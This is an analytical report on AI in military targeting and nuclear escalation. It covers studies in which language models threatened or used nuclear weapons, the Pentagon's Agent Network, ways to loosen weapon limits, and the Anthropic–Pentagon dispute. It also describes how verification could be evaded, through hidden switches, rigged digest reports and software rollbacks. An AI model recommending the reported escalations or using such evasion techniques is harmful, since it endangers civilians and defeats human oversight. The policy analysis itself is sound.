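In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model. The rates of nuclear threats and use are far lower than in Payne's games, perhaps because a single question has no opponent who keeps escalating. The models very rarely refused; GLM, for example, refused five times in 47,570 attempts.

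All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Planning software could easily ask the model each question five times and show how the answers split. Developers can also reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but this only makes the model repeat itself more often, whether it is right or wrong.

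Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect North Korea's real strategic position or a stereotype in the training data, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge from their design whether such differences are appropriate. Experts supplied the multiple-choice options, so the test also does not show which options a model would propose if it were planning by itself.

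### How the wording changes the answer

Touchent's experiment isolates the effect of wording more sharply. In it, a model advises a country that can destroy a defenceless rival with nuclear weapons and faces no possibility of retaliation. In one version, the country is already certain to win, so the attack is unnecessary. Touchent ran each combination of model, version and language 30 times.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs of that version with the English prompt and in none with the Japanese prompt. Touchent then added an instruction about which language the model should reason in.

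| Language of the prompt | Added instruction | Runs in which Claude Sonnet launched |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 40% |
| English | Reason in English | 93% |
| English | Reason in Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | None | 0% |
| Japanese | Reason in English | 80% |
| Japanese | Reason in Japanese | 7% |

The second row matters most to anyone who relies on prompts. Adding an instruction to reason in English to a prompt already written in English more than doubled the rate of nuclear attacks. Few engineers would think to repeat a safety test after such a seemingly harmless change.

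Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries strong associations with their victims. This is plausible because the model used more moral language when it reasoned in Japanese, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. The language effect is also not general, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

The launch rates are weak evidence about real crises. The prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win, left out any mention of civilians, and made a nuclear attack the surest way to victory. But critics who attribute the result to the prompt are partly confirming that the model's recommendation depends on the prompt's wording. If a few words can change the recommendation this much, a military user would have to test the exact prompt in use and retest it after every change.

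### The June 2026 plan for a network of agents

On 25 June 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced a project called Agent Network, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The two named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company.

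The department promises rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network. It says the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If that is accurate, the system has a human in the loop. However, the announcement does not explain whether software enforces the commander's approval or only procedure requires it, which documents the agents may read, or what the system logs. It also does not explain how far the agents narrow the options before a commander sees them. If they reduce 200 possible targets to three, they have excluded 197 before the commander makes the final choice.

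An intelligence security official at the department, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices were letting staff build their own agents. The official said that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one anonymous opinion, but it points to a practical weakness of enforced permissions, which somebody has to set and maintain for every agent.

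According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, but also says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It suggests using AI to compare data from several sources and confirm that a target is genuine. This could catch an outdated record like the one at Minab. But if a single model processes all the sources, its errors can affect every comparison, as they can in missile warning.

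### Targeting software as a weapon system

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the autonomous weapons governed by Directive 3000.09 should include the software that directs drones and missiles, not only the drones and missiles people usually have in mind. The directive's test concerns what a system does without an operator. Software that combines sensor data, picks a target and sends a drone to attack it does what the definition describes. Bondar and Mande would therefore extend the definition to any agent that meets this test, whether it is in a munition or in software.

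In Ukraine, drones reportedly carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A small attack drone can need three to six people to operate it, so both armies want software to coordinate the work. If that software assigns the targets, a review of each drone separately would miss the most important component, the software itself.

The argument is convincing for software that can complete an attack by itself. Its implications are less clear for software like Agent Network, which by the department's account leaves every decision to a commander. Under the proposed definition, such software would not be an autonomous weapon. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the invented planning system, and probably an agent that forecasts the weather for a bombing raid.

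Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, since Russia is ahead. Their case for urgency is somewhat inconsistent because CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded drones with true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

A narrower rule would cover any software that proposes, ranks or removes targets, even when a person approves each strike. It would exclude the weather forecast but include the model that omitted the four recent reports. Testers could give one group of officers the model's summary and another the original reports, then count how often the groups choose different targets.

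## Who can change or remove the limits

The Department of War promises that commanders will make every decision in Agent Network, but it could withdraw that promise with a new order. Limits written into code are only somewhat more durable, because they constrain the machine but its owners can still change or remove them.

### Four ways to loosen a limit

Suppose the drone in the earlier example needs a person's approval as well as a classifier score of at least 0.95 to attack a missile launcher inside a marked area.

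The operator can switch the drone to automatic mode, in which it attacks without waiting for approval unless the operator vetoes the attack. Switching takes seconds, and people outside the crew may not know it has happened. Some weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, need this option.

The unit can load a new mission file with a larger area, a longer time window or another type of target. It may have a good reason, such as a report that the launcher has moved.

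The maker can loosen a limit through a software update without changing the limit itself. Suppose a drone can propose an attack only when its classifier gives a target a score of 0.95 or more, and one civilian lorry in 200 scores that high. The maker then retrains the classifier to find camouflaged launchers, and now one lorry in 100 does. The threshold in the code is still 0.95, but the drone will propose twice as many attacks on civilian lorries.

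The ministry can rewrite the policy that required the limit. The drone operates as before until someone orders different software or a different procedure, but nobody has to ask for an exception to make that change.

| Who | What they can change | Time needed | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approval becomes a veto | Seconds | The rest of the crew |
| Unit | Area, time window, target list | Minutes to hours | Commander, legal officer |
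| Maker | The classifier, or the code that enforces the limits | Days to months | Testers |
| Ministry | Which limits a weapon must have | Months | The legislature, if it hears of the change |

Small changes multiply. If one officer doubles the search area, another doubles the time, and an update doubles the classifier's error rate, the expected number of wrong attacks rises by:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times

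Nobody approved an eightfold increase. To catch it, someone has to recalculate the total risk after every change, including changes that other people made.

Making every limit unchangeable would also be dangerous, because a system may need an urgent correction. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed in 1991 because its corrected software arrived a day late. A reasonable compromise is to let one person tighten a limit but require two to loosen it, much as Ronald Arkin's ethical governor requires two-key permission for changes to its permanent rules. This works for a drone used to attack lorries, but less well for air defence, where a tighter limit can let a missile through.

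### Who holds the key

Engineers can control updates with a digital signature. The maker computes a digest of the new software and signs it with a private key. The drone stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it refuses any software whose signature does not match. It also needs a version counter that only goes up. Without one, the drone could reinstall an old release that has a valid signature but lacks a newer limit.

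Whoever holds the private key decides what limits the drone has. If only the maker holds it, the maker can refuse to send an update during a war. If only the ministry holds it, the ministry can remove a limit without any outsider finding out. The drone could require signatures from both, but then either could block an urgent repair.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect at the Pentagon on 8 September. Testing will have to keep up with faster programming. A signature shows who approved the software but doesn't show how well it was tested.

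### The senior review

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 may require senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon. In that review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research for the second approval.

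Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it for urgent military need. The review is still a serious obstacle because three officials must sign their approval of a weapon that might kill the wrong people.

The review exists because the department chose to require it. Congress requires the Secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days, so the defence committees should learn of a rewrite, but it does not need their approval.

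### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

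The chapter concerns the future of targeting and does not authorise fielding any particular weapon. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That can be true alongside the chapter, since the official was describing the present. But the statement is weaker than a rule, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. According to the doctrine, relying on AI alone would also require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not include.

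In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December, the department had apparently not published the update.

The President's instructions leave open whether the update should loosen the limits. He wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone whose operator can only watch and report might meet that definition if someone can correct its software the next day.

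In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warns that a hasty rewrite could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians in host countries (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asks what would prevent such accidents and whether enemies might deliberately provoke them. Gallego wrote before any draft was public, so his letter is evidence of the risks, not of what the department intends.

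The President also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by Joe Biden and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The change shows how easily one president can remove a limit set by another. Other American statements still include much of what the guidance said, so the change does not indicate a plan to automate a launch.

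In the memorandum, the President also told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from an update that suddenly changes a classifier, but it also leaves a company that discovers a dangerous misuse with no technical way to stop it.

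### What the Senate committee proposed

A law would be harder to remove than a directive. On 10 June, five days after the President signed his memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules.

The bill would require weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would write the existing senior review into law, set up a store of reports on failures and near misses, and ban autonomous systems from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

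Records of the target selection data might help most. After the Minab school strike, officials, journalists and a software company disagreed about what the targeting system had contributed. Such records would settle part of a dispute like that if investigators outside the chain of command could read them.

Read literally, the requirement for supervision could exclude missiles that the Pentagon now accepts, which search for their targets in areas without communications. The Senate committee probably did not intend to ban them, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

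The bill would also give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the cut leaves too few staff, the office may be unable to run the tests against realistic enemies that the bill would require.

After the committee's vote, the full Senate and the House of Representatives would still have to agree on a text, and the President would have to sign it. The Democratic senators' language had a better chance of becoming law than the separate bills Democrats introduced around the same time, because the committee's Republican majority had accepted it.

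### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

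The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

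Anthropic's argument was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company knew how its models fail and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth argued for the Pentagon that a company must not hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If that is accurate, this arrangement would have been unworkable during a missile attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with the President, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep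 control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

The limits were weaker than this argument suggests, because Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically. It could not see the department's prompts, and once a model was on the department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the department and its contractors would test before use. The department's more substantial worry was that a model can also refuse a task because of its training, and changing the contract would not remove that refusal.

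### Two courts, two laws

The department had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no basis for suspecting sabotage and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

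On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had also examined that incident and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that the company had worked to fix the problem.

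Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing a restriction the government disliked. Even a developer who can send software updates might count as a risk, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

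Neither ruling lets a supplier keep its limits against the Pentagon's wishes. Even if Anthropic eventually wins on every claim, the Pentagon can still buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. A supplier's refusal can delay a use and make it public, but it can prevent the use only if no other supplier has a good enough product.

### The Geneva conference

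A treaty could stop a government from removing limits at will. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next.

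Russia delayed the opening of talks on autonomous weapons in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the last two days. He favours a treaty, but his account is detailed and supported by the final text.

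| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or other "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final version | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

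Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States, which has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, also opposed a binding agreement. Both countries worked to weaken the text. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, lists Israel as another opponent.

About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon. The month before, 163 states in a United Nations committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Such majorities could not force a decision in Geneva, because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block it.

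The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, since the experts can recommend a protocol when their two years end. She is right about the procedure, but Russia and the United States can block that recommendation as easily as they blocked this one.

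Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the countries with the largest programmes.

Governments can also leave a treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, and by February 2026 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left it because of the threat from Russia. The treaty still constrained them more than an ordinary policy would have, because each government had to announce its decision and wait.

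### Why a rival cannot easily check

Two states might agree that their drones will never attack without a person's approval, but an inspector could not confirm this limit by looking at a drone, because the airframe, camera and computer look the same with or without it.

Arms control usually relies on limits that people can see. When the United States converted its B-1B bombers to carry only conventional weapons, engineers welded metal sleeves into the mounts for nuclear cruise missiles, and Russian inspectors could look at the welds. Reversing the change would have meant work on every aircraft, whereas a drone's owner can replace its software, including any limits coded into it, in minutes.

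Inspectors could ask to see the approved code, compute its digest, and compare it with digests from drones chosen at random. The statistics are favourable. If 100 of 1,000 drones lack the limit and inspectors check 30, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent

But the drone's own computer reports the digest, and a rigged computer can report the right one while running different software. The owner can also load other software after the inspectors leave. Few states would let a rival's inspectors read the code, because the inspectors would learn how the drone recognises its targets, which would help their own army deceive it.

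Inspectors can test the drone's behaviour without seeing its source code, but these tests cannot rule out a hidden switch. Suppose a secret 40-bit radio code turns off the approval step. There are about 1.1 trillion such codes, so inspectors who tried a million would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Even a friendly customer has this difficulty. Lin observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to insert unwanted functions without detection, and the Pentagon has far better access to its suppliers' products than Russia would ever have to American drones.

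Observing attacks in war reveals a little more about whether people authorised them. If a swarm strikes 50 separate vehicles within two seconds of finding them, nobody approved each attack individually. A slower attack doesn't show that a person approved each strike, because software can be programmed to delay.

Rivals can more realistically check physical facts than software. These facts include how many drones a state has, how far they can fly and where it keeps them. A state can also remove a capability in hardware, for example by building a patrol drone that cannot carry a warhead. Such limits are crude, but an inspector can confirm them without trusting the owner's software.

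### Competition against predictability

Many people expect competition to push armies to remove the limits, because if one army waits for human approval and its enemy does not, the enemy shoots first. A counterargument is that commanders want predictable weapons, since an unpredictable one may attack their own troops.

A simple model shows what each side of the debate has to prove. Suppose two equal armies each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a battle. If one removes human approval and the other keeps it, the first army's chance rises to 70 per cent. Removing approval also causes accidents, which harm that army as much as losing c percentage points of its chance of winning.

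| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Army keeps approval | 50 | 30 |
| Army removes approval | 70 − c | 50 − c |

If c is below 20, each army does better by removing human approval, whatever its rival does. Both then remove it and get 50 − c each, less than the 50 they started with. If c is above 20, neither army gains by removing approval, so no treaty is needed to keep it.

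The reply about predictable weapons amounts to a claim that c is large. Good evidence supports this in some cases, such as the Pentagon's refusal to field the LOCAAS munition and the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control over Patriot. Gallego adds that if an American drone killed civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases to American forces, which gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident.

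An army counts only the harm to itself and its allies. Suppose that removing the requirement for human approval would gain an army 20 points but cause accidents that do 30 points of harm, 12 to the army and its allies and 18 to foreign civilians. The army compares 12 with 20 and removes the requirement, even though the total harm is greater than the gain.

An army that is losing a war may value a faster shot far more than it did in peacetime and worry less about accidents. The five countries that left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines had accepted its limits for years until they felt threatened.

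A commander can want a weapon to be predictable, staying inside its area and attacking only listed targets, and still prefer that it not wait for human approval. Competition therefore probably threatens some limits more than others. Armies have good reason to keep checks that stop a weapon from hitting their own troops. Requiring approval for each strike, or making a weapon turn back when its radio link fails, slows attacks or causes them to miss targets. Some of Ukraine's drones fit this pattern, since they now continue an attack after losing their signal, but towards targets that people chose beforehand.

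An army that overloads its reviewers also weakens approval, and an outside inspector would still find the approval step intact.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build affordable unmanned forces quickly. Its leaders want new powers from Congress, but they wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass legislation.
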